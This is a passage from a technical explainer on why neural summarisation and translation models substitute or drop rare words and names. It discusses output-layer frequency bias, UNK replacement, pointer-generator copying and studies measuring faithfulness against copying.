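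Arthur and colleagues had already tried a similar remedy with an explicit lexicon, a table that lists the possible translations of each source word with their probabilities. They built one automatically from the training sentences. At each step, the attention weights determine which source words' entries to use, and the program adds this term to the logit of each candidate:

$$\log(p_{\text{lex}}(w) + 0.001)$$

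The term is −6.9 for a word that the lexicon rules out and about zero for a word to which it gives a probability near one. The lexicon can therefore make the second word win even when the rest of the model gives the first nearly 1,000 times the probability. With this addition, the system translated both "Tunisia" and "extramarital affairs" correctly.

Unlike Nguyen and Chiang, they also measured the share of rare words in the reference translations that each system recovered, counting a word as rare if it occurred fewer than eight times. The lexicon raised this share from 17.4% to 50.0% on the travel phrases, but only from 17.7% to 19.3% on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto. On those articles, a version with extra entries from a handmade dictionary lowered the share to 16.7%.

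The travel test set has only 508 short sentences, so the 50% figure must come from a small number of rare words. The Kyoto articles are a harder test, with longer sentences and many more rare words. A learned lexicon also depends on the same few occurrences of each rare word as the neural model, and the program that matches words across the two languages makes errors on rare words. The baseline missed more than four in five rare words on both datasets, which is strong evidence of the problem, but the evidence that a direct link solves it is much more mixed.

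### Where other models keep word frequency

The excess norm may not be the whole problem, because models do not always store word frequency in the norm. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found a different arrangement in two families of language model, BERT and GPT-2. Just before these models compute their logits, they add a fixed vector to $z$. This adds a constant to each word's logit, and the constant is higher for common words, which is the reverse of the pattern in Nguyen and Chiang's offsets.

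Kobayashi and colleagues removed the vector and measured how far the models' average predictions diverged from the word frequencies in the training text, with zero meaning a perfect match. In the smallest GPT-2, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 as probability moved from common words to rare ones. In the largest, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so that model must hold most of its information about frequency somewhere else.

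The preference for common words can be useful. Removing the vector raised the smallest model's perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9 and made its text much less like human writing, but it raised the largest model's perplexity only from 11.4 to 12.1. Reducing the vector to 70% of its strength made the largest model's text slightly more varied with almost no loss of quality. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that promoting rare words does less harm in larger models because they predict rare words from context about as precisely as common ones. This agrees with the Bayes calculation, in which prior frequency matters less when the context provides better evidence.

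Another approach removes the competition between words. *Von Mises-Fisher Loss for Training Sequence to Sequence Models with Continuous Outputs* (Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2018) describes a translation system without a softmax over the vocabulary. Its decoder produces a vector, and the system outputs the word whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The embeddings are trained separately on large amounts of text and then kept fixed, so translation training does not move the vectors of rare words.

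For French-to-English translation, each system was scored from 0 to 1 on how accurately it produced words of different frequencies in the training data. The score combines precision and recall.

| Occurrences in training | Softmax | Predicted embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 5–9 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 10–99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 100–999 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
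| 1,000 or more | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The softmax model's accuracy falls by half for words that occur fewer than ten times. The odd result for words that occurred once may come from a separate step that fills in unknown words from a dictionary or copies them from the source. Predicting embeddings helps only with the rare words, as we would expect if frequency were the cause. However, the English embeddings came from more than four billion tokens of other text, in which those words are less rare, and Kumar and Tsvetkov attribute the improvement to this. The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the softmax.

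The new system still handles rare words worse than common ones, and the wrong words it produces are often close to the right ones in the embedding space. Many are synonyms or paraphrases, which do little harm in a translation, but replacing a name or number with a nearby one introduces an error.

### Tests in summarisers

A direct test would change how a summariser's output layer treats frequency and then count the rare-word substitutions. The closest experiment is in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Okumura, 2024). The researchers used BART, which learns from a large body of general text before it learns to summarise, and whose vocabulary consists of words and word fragments.

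In BART, the nearest neighbours of the rare token "everlasting" were mostly unrelated tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that embeddings tend to group by frequency, so that rare tokens lie near other rare tokens whatever they mean. This complicates the account that began with "Tunisia" and "Norway". A word needs a certain amount of training before its embedding lies near those of words with similar meanings, and the rarest words may never get enough. That might explain See and colleagues' "assimilation" and "maze", which have no obvious connection in meaning, better than a confusion between near-synonyms would.

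Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct embeddings from dictionary definitions, then replaced BART's embeddings for rare tokens with the reconstructed ones before training BART on summaries. ROUGE-1 rose from 43.57 to 43.78 on the whole CNN/Daily Mail test set. On the 65 test articles whose reference summaries had at least 5% rare tokens, it rose from 34.99 to 36.11, a gain about five times as large, and ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also rose by more than a point.

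Poor embeddings of rare words seem to make a summariser worse, mainly where rare words matter. But 65 articles is a small sample, and ROUGE does not measure factual accuracy. The new model may have replaced fewer rare words with wrong ones, or just mentioned more of the right topics.

They also tested what BART retained about rare tokens after reading them. A simple classifier used the model's internal vectors to decide whether each of 156 rare tokens was a number below 1,000, a number above 1,000 or something else. It was right 96.4% of the time with the original embeddings and 98.3% with the new ones. The original model therefore already represented the general category of a rare token. To reproduce a figure such as 600,000, it would also need to distinguish that number from every other large number, which this test does not measure.

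Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, tested a setup closer to See and colleagues' baseline. They took the version of that summariser that can copy source words and forced it to choose every word from its vocabulary. One article was about Raheem Sterling, a 20-year-old Liverpool footballer with six goals that season. The normal summary gave the correct number of goals, but the forced one described a 19-year-old with four goals in one sentence and three in the next. It also opened with a match between Manchester United and Manchester City that the article does not mention.

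Wilber and colleagues suggest that the model's preference for frequent phrases contributes to errors like these, though they did not count phrases in the training data. The result also comes from a model that had learned to rely on copying, so its vocabulary scores may be worse than those of a model trained without copying. But the model got "six", "20" and "liverpool" wrong even though they are hardly rare words in British sports news, so a shortage of training examples cannot be the only reason a summariser writes the wrong word.

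## What happens to a name outside the vocabulary?

See and colleagues' baseline never wrote "thiem" because the name was not on the model's list of 50,000 words. It had no row in the output layer and got no score at any step, so a shortage of training examples does not explain its absence. In *Pointing the Unknown Words*, Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016) call this the unknown word problem, to distinguish it from the rare word problem, which affects listed words. Adding an unknown word to the list often only makes it a rare word.

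### Why the list is short

Every word in the vocabulary adds computation at every step. Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014) explain in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* that the softmax has to score the whole vocabulary before it can give any single word a probability. Memory use also grows in proportion to vocabulary size. Translation systems at the time usually kept only the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent words.

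In See and colleagues' baseline, each vocabulary word requires 128 parameters for its embedding, 256 for its row in the output layer and one for its offset. Expanding the vocabulary from 50,000 words to 150,000 therefore added 38.5 million parameters to a model that had 21.5 million. Training time nearly doubled, from 4 days and 14 hours to 8 days and 21 hours.

A large input vocabulary takes less computation than a large output vocabulary, because the encoder only looks up the words that occur in the article. Nallapati and colleagues used 150,000 words for articles and 60,000 for summaries. To save time, they also restricted the output layer for each batch to 2,000 words, drawn from that batch's articles and the most frequent summary words. The model still could not write any word outside the 60,000.

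The cut-off loses little text, because most distinct words are rare. In Jean and colleagues' French data, the 50,000 most frequent words make up 97.3% of the training text, and the next 450,000 add 2.2%. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) put that training set at 348 million French words in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*. So the first 50,000 words occur about 6,800 times each on average, and the next 450,000 about 17 times each.

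Small gaps in vocabulary coverage affect many sentences. Luong and colleagues found an average of 1.33 unknown words per test sentence with a vocabulary of 40,000 French words. Many unknown words are names, which news summaries often need.

### From "muhammadu buhari" to "UNK UNK"

Before the encoder processes an article, the program replaces every word outside the vocabulary with UNK, so all these words share one embedding. *Efficient summarization with read-again and copy mechanism* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2016) argues that this confuses the model, because the words can have very different meanings.

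The encoder's vector at an UNK still contains information about the surrounding words. In the Nigerian article, it could represent a man who has just won the presidency, but not his name, Muhammadu Buhari. The decoder can therefore refer to the right person and write "UNK UNK". This output counts as correct in the training loss because the reference summaries also have UNK in place of the name.

The summary of the tennis report was worse. The model's vocabulary includes "dominic" and "bedene" but not "thiem" or "aljaz", so in its input the man Murray beat is "dominic UNK" and the other player is "UNK bedene". The best available answer was "dominic UNK", but the model wrote "UNK bedene". The vocabulary explains why Thiem's surname is missing, but not why Bedene's appears.

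The decoder may have first produced UNK for Thiem. Its next input would then have been the UNK embedding, which "thiem" and "aljaz" share, and "bedene" comes straight after "aljaz" in the article. We would need the attention weights to check this.

Sometimes the model substitutes a harmless word from its vocabulary. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a summariser without a copy mechanism turned a "headmaster" who taught children into a "teacher", which is less specific but true. In another, Angola planned to refit its ageing military jets, and the summary began "angola to UNK", with UNK replacing the key verb.

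A model can also output UNK for a word that is in its vocabulary. See and colleagues italicise words outside the vocabulary, but they do not italicise "jackson martinez", the footballer whom the baseline called "james UNK", so his surname was probably in the vocabulary.

### Would a longer list help?

See and colleagues also trained their baseline with a 150,000-word vocabulary. ROUGE-1 fell from 31.33 to 30.49, and ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L fell as well. The drop is larger than the margin of error of at most 0.25 either way.

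The 100,000 added words are all rarer than the words already on the list. Suppose they make up 3% of the 16 million tokens in the training summaries. Each would then be the correct answer about five times per pass through the data, which is very little training for a row of 256 numbers. Input embeddings for these words also get little training. The smaller model reads an unlisted name as UNK, whose embedding is well trained, but a newly listed name gets its own embedding, which starts out random and changes only when the name occurs.

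This is probably part of the reason for the drop, but the larger model also had nearly three times as many parameters to fit to the same data. See and colleagues monitored the loss on held-out articles to decide when to stop training, but used no other method to limit overfitting.

Other experiments found that longer lists helped. Zeng and colleagues varied the output vocabulary of a headline-writing model without a copy mechanism:

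| Output vocabulary | ROUGE-1 | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.4 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 20.6 | 0.08 |
| 15,000 | 25.3 | 0.11 |
| 30,000 | 26.9 | 0.16 |
| 69,000 | 27.8 | 0.36 |

The gains get smaller as the vocabulary grows, and the last increase in size more than doubles the time. These headlines come from Gigaword, where the rarest words have already been replaced with UNK, so even the largest vocabulary leaves out the words that would have had the least training.

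A large vocabulary can evidently work if the training suits it. In translation, Jean and colleagues used up to 500,000 words. For English to French, BLEU rose from 29.97 with a 30,000-word vocabulary to 32.68 with the larger one. For English to German, it rose only from 16.46 with 50,000 words to 16.95. Jean and colleagues had far more text than See and colleagues. They also compared the correct word with only part of the vocabulary at each training step, so most rare words did not have their scores lowered as they normally would.

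In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) trained language models on the same data with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 items. These vocabularies include word fragments, so no word has to become UNK. With the largest vocabulary, the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 to 13.40, which means the probability the model gave the correct rare word fell from about 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 660,000. The overall loss still fell slightly, because the model predicted the 2,500 most common words better.

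For the same reason, See and colleagues' ROUGE scores are weak evidence of how well their models handle names. In a 56-word summary compared with a reference of the same length, one matching word adds about 1.8 points of ROUGE-1. A drop of 0.84 therefore means about one fewer matching word in every two summaries, and it could be any word. The larger model might have got more names right and still scored lower because it got more ordinary words wrong.

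ROUGE also gives no credit for either "UNK" or a wrong name. The reference summary for the football article doesn't mention Jackson Martinez, so even his correct name would have earned no credit. To find out whether the longer list helped with names, someone would have to count the correct and incorrect names in both sets of summaries.

### Filling in the UNKs afterwards

Luong and colleagues kept the vocabulary small and trained a translation system to record where each unknown word came from. They used a separate program to match the words of each training sentence with those of its translation, then replaced each unknown word in the translation with a numbered marker instead of a plain UNK. The number, from −7 to 7, gives the difference in position between the unknown word and its source word. A marker of 5, for example, means that the source word is five positions earlier in its sentence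 than the marker is in the translation. After the system translates a sentence, another program uses each marker to find the source word and inserts its dictionary translation. If the dictionary has no entry, the program copies the source word unchanged, which is usually right for a name.

With a 40,000-word French vocabulary, this raised the BLEU score of a six-layer system from 30.4 to 32.7. The gain was smaller with 80,000 words (from 31.5 to 33.1) because there were fewer unknown words to repair. Their best system gained 4.8 points on the 500 test sentences with the most rare words.

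In one published failure, a sentence describes the Mozambican party Renamo "abandoning the 1992 peace accord". The marker for the unknown verb pointed to "was" instead of "abandoning", so the finished translation says that Renamo *was* the peace accord. Before the repair, a reader could at least see that a word was missing.

A summariser wouldn't need the dictionary, since the article and summary are in the same language. But the markers don't suit summarisation because the distance between a word and its source can vary greatly, as Gulcehre and colleagues point out. "Thiem" first appears as roughly the 54th token of the tennis report, but it belongs at about the fifth token of the summary.

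Jean and colleagues' method replaces each UNK with the source word that has the highest attention weight at that step, or with a dictionary translation of that word. This raised the BLEU score of their French translation system with a 30,000-word vocabulary from 29.97 to 33.08. Their system with a 500,000-word vocabulary gained only 0.75 because it produced UNK less often.

The method assumes that attention is highest on the word that UNK stands for, but sometimes it is higher on another word. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that attention can differ greatly from the word-by-word correspondence between a sentence and its translation. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) attributes the difference to attention on context words that influence the current word. Attention on these words can help the decoder,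 but the replacement is wrong when one of them has the highest weight. If "dominic" had a weight of 0.4 and "thiem" 0.35 when the decoder produced UNK, "dominic UNK" would become "dominic dominic" instead of "dominic thiem".

Even perfect attention wouldn't correct a wrong word the decoder has already chosen. Suppose the decoder writes "andy murray beat UNK bedene" when Murray did not play Bedene. The obvious replacement for UNK is "aljaz", so the summary would give the wrong opponent's full name, and a reader would have less reason to doubt it.

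### Replacing names with codes

Nallapati and colleagues avoided most unknown names by using the version of CNN/Daily Mail in which each name is a code such as "@entity5". Hermann and colleagues had introduced the codes to test whether a model could use the article to answer questions, rather than rely on what is common in the news. A simple model trained on the *Daily Mail* would predict that the thing someone hopes to cure is cancer, whatever the article said.

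The codes also help with rare names. A name may occur in only a few articles, but "@entity5" occurs in many, so its embedding gets plenty of training. *Question Answering from Unstructured Text by Retrieval and Comprehension* (2017) gives the same reason for using codes in question answering. In a summariser, they would also make a wrongly inserted name like Mariah Carey easier to catch, because a program could check whether the code occurs in the article.

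But the summariser then depends on other software to find the names and decide which mentions refer to the same thing. If that software gives two people one code, the summariser can't tell them apart. The summariser also loses any information contained in the name itself, for instance that the United Nations is an organisation. See and colleagues preferred the original text because it needs no such preparation.

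Codes don't prevent mix-ups either. One of the articles Nallapati and colleagues print is about a director, "@entity5", who has left a superhero film that is still due out in June. One of their models produced the director's code but attached it to the film's June release, writing that "@entity5 is still set for release".

### Pointing at unknown words

Gulcehre and colleagues gave the decoder a second output layer whose options are the positions in the source text. At each step, a small network called a switch selects whether to write a word from the vocabulary or point to a position and copy the word found there. Unlike Luong and colleagues' markers, the pointer can reach any position. Nallapati and colleagues built a similar switch and note that it can point to an unknown word even though the encoder receives only UNK, because the surrounding words help identify the position. The program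 then copies the original word from the article.

In a small artificial test, Gulcehre and colleagues' model had to find the rarest word in a sequence of seven. With pointers for the 60 rarest words in a vocabulary of 600, it was wrong 17.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary softmax. The result is good evidence that pointing to a rare word can be easier than generating it, though the task used no real language.

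The gain on Gigaword headlines was much smaller, with ROUGE-1 rising from 34.87 to 35.19. The switch had little to learn from because the training data contained only 2.7 pointers per 100 examples. The validation data contained 9.1, so unknown words were more than three times as common in new text. Gulcehre and colleagues then replaced names with codes and trained the model to point to the codes, which gave 161 pointers per 100 examples. ROUGE-1 rose by even less, from 34.89 to 35.11. They suspect the codes had already solved most of the problem.

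Nallapati and colleagues report that their switch used pointers very accurately, for phrases as well as names, but that the overall improvement was not significant. Neither paper counts how many names the models got right with and without the pointer.

A sentence can be false even when its names are correct. In *Query-Based Abstractive Summarization Using Neural Networks*, Hasselqvist, Helmertz and Kågebäck (2017) built a summariser with a switch and an output vocabulary of only 20,000 words. According to one article, Barack Obama wanted rules to stop internet providers selling faster delivery to services such as Netflix. In the summary, "obama 's chief executive of netflix" refuses to let users access the service, a claim that does not appear in the article.

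On Gigaword, Nallapati and colleagues trained their switch to point only when the summary word was missing from the output vocabulary, and to generate the word otherwise. This is the switch's main weakness for rare-word substitution. "Thwart" was in See and colleagues' vocabulary, so a switch trained this way would have learned to generate it rather than copy it, and the output layer could have given "destabilize" a higher probability.

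## Does copying words from the source remove the errors?

A copy mechanism can help with "thwart" only if the model can copy words that it could also generate. See and colleagues' second model, the pointer-generator, can either copy or generate any word in the article that is also in its vocabulary, and it adds the two probabilities together. The training data doesn't label which words to copy and which to generate, so the model has to learn when to do each.

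### Two routes to the same word

At each step the model computes a generation probability, $p_{\text{gen}}$:

$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_{h^*}^{\top} h_t^* + w_s^{\top} s_t + w_x^{\top} x_t + b_{\text{ptr}})$$

The inputs are the context vector $h_t^*$, the decoder state $s_t$ and the embedding $x_t$ of the previous summary word. The model learns the vectors $w_{h^*}$, $w_s$ and $w_x$ and the number $b_{\text{ptr}}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

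With probability $p_{\text{gen}}$, the next word comes from the output layer. Otherwise the model copies the word at some position in the article. The attention weights already sum to one, so they can serve directly as the probabilities of copying from each position. The probability of copying a word $w$ is the total weight on all the positions where it occurs:

$$P_{\text{copy}}(w) = \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} a_i^t$$

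Adding the two routes gives the word's overall probability:

$$P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,P_{\text{copy}}(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

Here is one step with invented numbers. The output layer gives "thwart" a probability of 0.1 and "destabilize" 0.3, the generation probability is 0.3, and the attention weight on "thwart" is 0.6. Then:

$$P(\text{thwart}) = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

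$$P(\text{destabilize}) = 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

The output layer alone would make "destabilize" three times as probable as "thwart". In the mixture, "thwart" is five times as probable, because "destabilize" does not occur in the article and copying adds nothing to its probability. With the same attention, "thwart" would remain more probable at any generation probability below 0.75.

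The correction depends on attention. If the weight on "thwart" were only 0.05, its total would be 0.065, and "destabilize" would again have the higher total. If most of the weight were on "instability" a few words later, the model would probably copy that instead.

Copying also raises the probability of words outside the vocabulary. The output layer gives "Thiem" a probability of zero, but an attention weight of 0.6 would raise it to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, nearly as high as that of "thwart".

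The copying term trains the same attention weights and the same switch on every copied word, instead of keeping a separate row of weights for each word. A word that occurs five times in the reference summaries therefore benefits from what the model learned by copying other words. Rarity still matters a little, because the encoder reads each word in its vocabulary through that word's own input embedding.

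Copying also changes what the output layer learns. In the example, generation supplies only 0.03 of the 0.45, or 7%, so if "thwart" is the correct word, the gradient on its row in the output layer is only 7% as large as in the baseline. At steps where the correct word is absent from the article, training pushes the row for "thwart" away at full strength. The output layer of a pointer-generator may therefore become worse at producing rare words, which does no harm as long as the model copies them.

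Gu, Lu and colleagues had built a similar model without a switch, CopyNet, in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2016). It computes a copy score for each source position, separate from the attention weights, and normalises the copy and vocabulary scores in one softmax, so raising a copy score lowers the probability of generating a word from the vocabulary.

CopyNet was also tested on artificial sequences, in which a model had to reproduce strings of up to 15 random symbols in the right place. When the rule had one string to repeat once, a model with ordinary attention got 69.4% of the outputs exactly right, and CopyNet got 93.7%. For rules with two strings, the figures were 2.6% and 77.5%. All the symbols came from a vocabulary of 1,000, so out-of-vocabulary words did not cause the failures. Models with attention but no copy mechanism seem to be bad at reproducing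 strings exactly, at least when the surrounding symbols give no clue to them.

### What the pointer changed

See and colleagues trained the pointer-generator on the same articles as the baseline, with the same 50,000-word vocabulary. The pointer adds 1,153 parameters to a model of 21.5 million. ROUGE-1 rose from 31.33 to 36.44 and ROUGE-2 from 11.81 to 15.66, after 12.8 passes through the training data instead of 33. Because so little else changed, the higher scores are strong evidence that the pointer increased the overlap with the reference summaries.

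The evidence that copying removes factual errors is much weaker. See and colleagues write that the new model copies details correctly almost every time and that "there are no fabrications", but they are describing summaries of one article in a figure, the Nigerian one. They did not count errors in a sample. Even in that figure, the pointer-generator's summary states that the new president plans to "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". The article mentions the northeast only as the place where he wants to curb violence.

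The eight printed articles allow a rough check. Each comes with two pointer-generator summaries, one of them from a version with a coverage mechanism, which tracks the total attention each source position has received and discourages the model from attending to the same positions again. Neither version repeats any of the twelve baseline errors in the earlier table.

In six of the twelve cases, at least one version gives the correct detail, including "thwart", Jackson Martinez and Saili's nationality. In the other six, neither version mentions the detail. The model leaves out Cecily Strong, and it mentions free childcare without giving the number of children. Of the two uncommon words, it gets "thwart" right and avoids "assimilation" by summarising different sentences. This is better for the reader, but only half of the improvement comes from reproducing the detail correctly.

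Copying alone is enough to explain the gain in ROUGE. *On the Abstractiveness of Neural Document Summarization* (Zhang, Yao and Yan, 2018) removed the output layer from the pointer-generator, so that it could only copy. This copy-only system scored 37.44 on ROUGE-1, a point higher than the full system. Three people rated both systems' summaries of 30 articles and found them about equally relevant (3.37 out of 5 for the copy-only system and 3.44 for the full one).

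Some of the gain from copying may come from handling words missing from the model's vocabulary. In *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained models whose vocabulary included word fragments, so they could spell any word. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 was 39.79 without a pointer and 40.03 with one. They conclude that an ordinary attention model with such a vocabulary can learn most copying without a pointer.

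This suggests that much of See and colleagues' five-point gain came from names and other unlisted words, and less from rare words like "thwart". But the two experiments differ in other ways, including a rule in the later one that stops the decoder from repeating itself. ROUGE could also miss an improvement in a few important words.

Shen and colleagues asked people to judge the faithfulness of 100 headlines from models trained on Gigaword. The score was 0.61 without the pointer and 0.65 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

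### How much does the model still write itself?

During training, the mean generation probability rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, but it was only 0.17 when the finished model wrote summaries. See and colleagues think this is probably because the decoder no longer has a human summary to follow. Human summaries often depart from the article, but a decoder that has just copied three words in a row is likely to copy the fourth.

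The version with coverage copied 35% of its sentences whole from the article, compared with 1.3% for the human reference summaries. Zhang, Yao and Yan counted differently and got 70% for this model and 3.5% for the references. The model copies far more than people do by either count.

The output layer can also produce words that are in the article, so a generation probability of 0.17 does not mean that 17% of the words are new. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) found that 0.6% of the words in this model's summaries were missing from the article, compared with 12.4% in the reference summaries.

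Much of what the model generates is punctuation. Wilber and colleagues recorded the generation probability for each token in the test summaries and found a mean of 0.20 overall but 0.92 for the punctuation at the end of sentences. This punctuation made up 92% of the tokens with a probability above 0.95. The probability was lowest for currency symbols, interjections and proper nouns, and also low for numbers. So the model had learned to copy the kinds of word that are most dangerous to get wrong, and to use the output layer mainly to end a sentence early or join two pieces of text.

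See and colleagues' model does sometimes rephrase the article. In two of their examples, "andy murray defeated dominic thiem" and "manchester united beat aston villa 3-1", the verbs are new and the names and score are right. They note that the training data has many sports summaries of this form, which may be why the model departs from the article's wording most confidently in sports stories.

Besides forcing the model to generate every word, Wilber and colleagues tried milder settings. They set a minimum, $p_{\min}$, and rescaled the model's own generation probability to lie above it:

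$$p_{\text{gen}}^* = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\,p_{\text{gen}}$$

For the article about Raheem Sterling, minimums of 0.25 and 0.5 introduced no false details. At 0.75, the summary correctly gave his goal count as six in one sentence but gave it as three in the next. The false age and the invented Manchester match appeared only when the model could not copy at all. Fairly little copying was evidently enough to keep most details right, though this is only one article.

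### False sentences made of correct words

A copied word can still end up in the wrong sentence. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, had three people compare the pointer-generator's summaries of 100 random CNN/Daily Mail articles with the articles themselves. A majority found factual errors in 8 summaries. The annotators also reported incomplete sentences in 22. With a sample of 100, the true rate of factual errors could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%.

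Their examples include three common patterns:

- **Wrong subject.** A woman raising money for an injured stray dog set up a Facebook page. The summary leaves out the sentence that introduces her, so "she 's also created a facebook page" refers to the dog.
- **A sentence cut short.** Health officials warned people not to eat Blue Bell ice cream made at one plant in Oklahoma. The summary stops before the plant, which turns this into a warning about everything the company makes.
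- **A false join.** The video game *Space Invaders* was developed in Japan in the late 1970s, and its real-life counterparts were now a topic in "japan 's corridors of power". In the summary, the game was developed in the corridors of power.

Every word in these passages comes from the article, and none of the errors involves replacing a rare word. This fits the idea that copying removes rare-word substitution but not other errors. But Chawla and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate these patterns and did not classify all eight summaries.

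Many of the errors have been traced to jumps in the model's attention from one part of the source to another. One article, which previews several news stories, says that Senator Rand Paul has announced in Louisville, Kentucky, that he will run for president. It also says that in Ferguson, Missouri, "the shadow of michael brown" and the protests over his shooting will loom over the city's elections. The model copied "in louisville, kentucky," and then continued with the words that follow "missouri," so its sentence places the shooting and the protests in Kentucky.

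The attention formula suggests how this could happen. At a given step, only the encoder's vector $h_i$ differs between positions. If two commas have almost the same vector, they get almost the same attention at every step, even in different sentences. The model may then copy the first comma and carry on from the second. Chawla and colleagues call this the shunting effect. They show it in attention maps for two articles but do not measure how similar the encoder's vectors are, so this explanation of the jumps is still a hypothesis.

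Their remedy uses separate software to find every mention of each person or thing in the article. The model then gets a bonus for moving its attention between clauses about the same person or thing. Annotators preferred the new summaries on factual correctness for 31 of the 100 articles, including seven of the eight whose earlier summaries had contained errors. The researchers do not report how many summaries got worse or how many errors the new model made, so we can't work out a new error rate.

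Joining parts of two source sentences can also produce good summaries, because it is a normal way to shorten a text. A rule against it would remove good results along with the errors, as would a rule against substituting words.

### When copying is not enough

The BBC summaries in XSum use so much new wording that a model cannot imitate them by copying. Wilber and colleagues trained a pointer-generator on them, and its mean generation probability was 0.83, four times as high as on CNN/Daily Mail. It copied mainly names and parts of quotations.

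One article reports that the actress Tippi Hedren, then 86, had accused the director Alfred Hitchcock of sexual harassment. The model's summary gave her name as "actress hitchcock hedren". Another version of the model, which used the coverage mechanism, generated a summary in which "actress hitchcock hitchcock" had died at the age of 86. The surname and age are in the article, but the death is invented. Copying names and numbers correctly does not make a summary accurate if the output layer supplies a false event.

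Shen and colleagues give a similar example. Lamar Odom, a former basketball player, was found unresponsive at a brothel in Nevada and taken to hospital. The source article mentions that the National Basketball Association had once suspended him under its anti-drug policy and named him "sixth man of the year". Their pointer-generator produced a summary in which "a former nba sixth man has been arrested on suspicion of anti-drug offences" in California. They note that the error occurs where the model switches from copying to generating.

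XSum may simply be a harder dataset, and a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail might write more in its own words without making such mistakes. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) took See and colleagues' trained model and changed only the beam search. Their version penalises a partial summary if its average generation probability so far is below 0.4.

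In a trial on 500 articles, this raised the average only from 0.24 to 0.29, but it reduced the copying of long passages. On the full test set, the share of 25-word sequences copied directly from the article fell from 28.7% to 3.9%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.82 to 36.22.

Weber and colleagues did not check their summaries for factual errors. One of the two articles they use to illustrate the benefits says that photographs of detainees "wo n't be made public right away", but the new summary says the photos "may have been made public right away". This error reverses the meaning, as "destabilize" did, but involves only common words. The summary from ordinary beam search, which copied three sentences from the article, does not contain it.

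### Is a more faithful summariser just one that copies more?

If copying is the safest way to write a true sentence, a new model could score better on faithfulness just by copying more. Two studies tried to separate faithfulness from copying.

Durmus and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 200 sentences from each of several systems. They left out sentences copied exactly from all or an unbroken part of a source sentence, assuming these are very likely to be faithful. The measure of new wording is the share of three-word sequences that do not occur in the article.

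| Training data | System | New wording | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Pointer-generator with coverage | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Sentence selection, then pointer-generator | 50% | 68% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Word selection, then pointer-generator | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BertSum | 39% | 95% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | Convolutional network without copying | 99% | 39% |
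| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% |

Durmus and colleagues describe a trade-off between new wording and faithfulness. The trade-off is clear between the two datasets, since every system tested on both is much less faithful on XSum, but it is hard to see within CNN/Daily Mail. There, the first three systems differ greatly in new wording but by only six points in faithfulness. BertSum, whose encoder was pretrained on a large body of general text, uses three times as much new wording as the pointer-generator and is far more faithful. Copying is one way to be faithful, but a better model can reword more and make fewer errors.

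The 70% for the pointer-generator covers only its riskiest sentences, the ones that were not exact copies. The judges never saw the exact copies, which made up about 70% of all its CNN/Daily Mail sentences. If those were all faithful, the unfaithful sentences would be 30% of the remaining 30%, or about 9% of the total. The true figure may be higher, because exact copies can also be unfaithful. The cut-off warning about Blue Bell copies part of a sentence exactly, so this estimate would count it as faithful.

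On CNN/Daily Mail, most of the errors came from wrongly combining pieces of the article. For example, a system that selects words before passing them to a pointer-generator wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth. On XSum, most of the errors were information that was not in the article.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) controlled for the amount of copying. They sorted the Gigaword training pairs into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the article, and trained the pretrained model BART separately on each group. This shows how faithful a summariser becomes when its training examples copy more, without other improvements. Three people judged each of 200 headlines per system.

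| Model | Words found in the article | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the group with least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the group with most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Training only on supported words | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

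Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least well. The next method ignores words in the training headlines that an automatic checker marks as unsupported. These methods make the ordinary model more faithful, by 3.8 and 3.0 points respectively, but also make it copy more. At their levels of copying, a straight line between the third and fourth groups gives an expected faithfulness of about 87.8% and 87.5% from copying alone. Both methods fall short of these figures, and Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying.

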